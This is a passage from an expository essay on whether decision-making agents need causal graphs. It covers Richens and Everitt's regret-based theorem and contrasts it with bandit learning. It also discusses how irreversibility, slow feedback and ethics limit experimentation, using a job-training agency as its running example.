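Richens and Everitt generalise this to almost every decision task that meets their assumptions. If an agent chooses optimally under every change of a certain kind, its choices determine the graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its utility. The changes include fixing a variable, shifting its value, and random mixtures of these. If the agent's regret is at most δ, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the recovered graph may lack weak arrows. Conversely, they prove that an agent with a good approximate causal model can find low-regret choices after any such change.

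The results don't conflict, because the agents face different tests. A bandit agent faces the same environment in every round, sees its rewards, and can keep trying until something works. Richens and Everitt's agent knows what has changed but must choose well without any practice in the changed environment. If one of the switches on the ten-switch machine jams in the wrong position, the bandit agent doesn't know whether the output will suffer, so it has to experiment again. An agent can say at once what to do after any switch jams only if it knows which switches matter.

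Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't quite cover that example. It applies only to tasks where the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as the bet. They expect, but haven't proved, that it extends to tasks where the decision does, such as setting switches. The theorem also concerns what an agent must know, not how it should learn it. If the training data can't distinguish A from B, no training method can guarantee an agent that invests well at every q.

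Whether an agent needs the graph therefore depends on how much will change and how easily it can try again. The agency would not need the graph if it only had to choose between three fixed policies in a stable economy, because it could compare them directly. To predict what would happen after a change in the school system or in who could enrol, it would need to understand why training works.

### When an agent can't experiment

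Regret bounds for bandits depend on the agent being able to recover from a bad round, which some actions make impossible. If the agency closed its training centres as an experiment, the instructors might find other jobs and the agency might be unable to reopen. It would have to consider the loss of that option when deciding whether to run the experiment. When a single mistake could be catastrophic, the agent may do better to defer to a mentor, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does, or to test only on a small scale.

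A small test that trains 100 people doesn't show what would happen if everyone trained and competed for the same vacancies. To measure that, the agency would have to train everyone in some randomly chosen towns and compare those towns with others, which is slower and more expensive.

Slow results rule out learning by trial and error even when each trial is harmless. If it takes a year to see who finds work, an agency that tests one person at a time will need 100 years to get 100 results, and the economy will have changed long before then. It can test 100 people at once, but then it can't use the early results to choose the later tests. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't make random decisions and wait to see who recovers, and so has to rely on causal knowledge from elsewhere.

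The most informative experiment may also be unethical. Researchers can't assign people to smoke, and the agency may have no right to bar people from a course or force them to take one. Sometimes a more acceptable experiment answers the same question. Under A and B, training a randomly chosen person is as informative as barring one from training. If more people apply than there are places, the agency can allocate them by lottery, although this measures the effect only on people who apply.

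The agency could also send invitations to a random half of the population and leave everyone free to choose whether to train. If the invitations raise the share who train from 50% to 70%, employment among the people invited should rise by 8 points under graph A and not at all under graph B. That effect is a fifth of the 40-point difference the agency would see under A if it assigned people to train or not, so it would need about 25 times as many people to measure the effect equally well.
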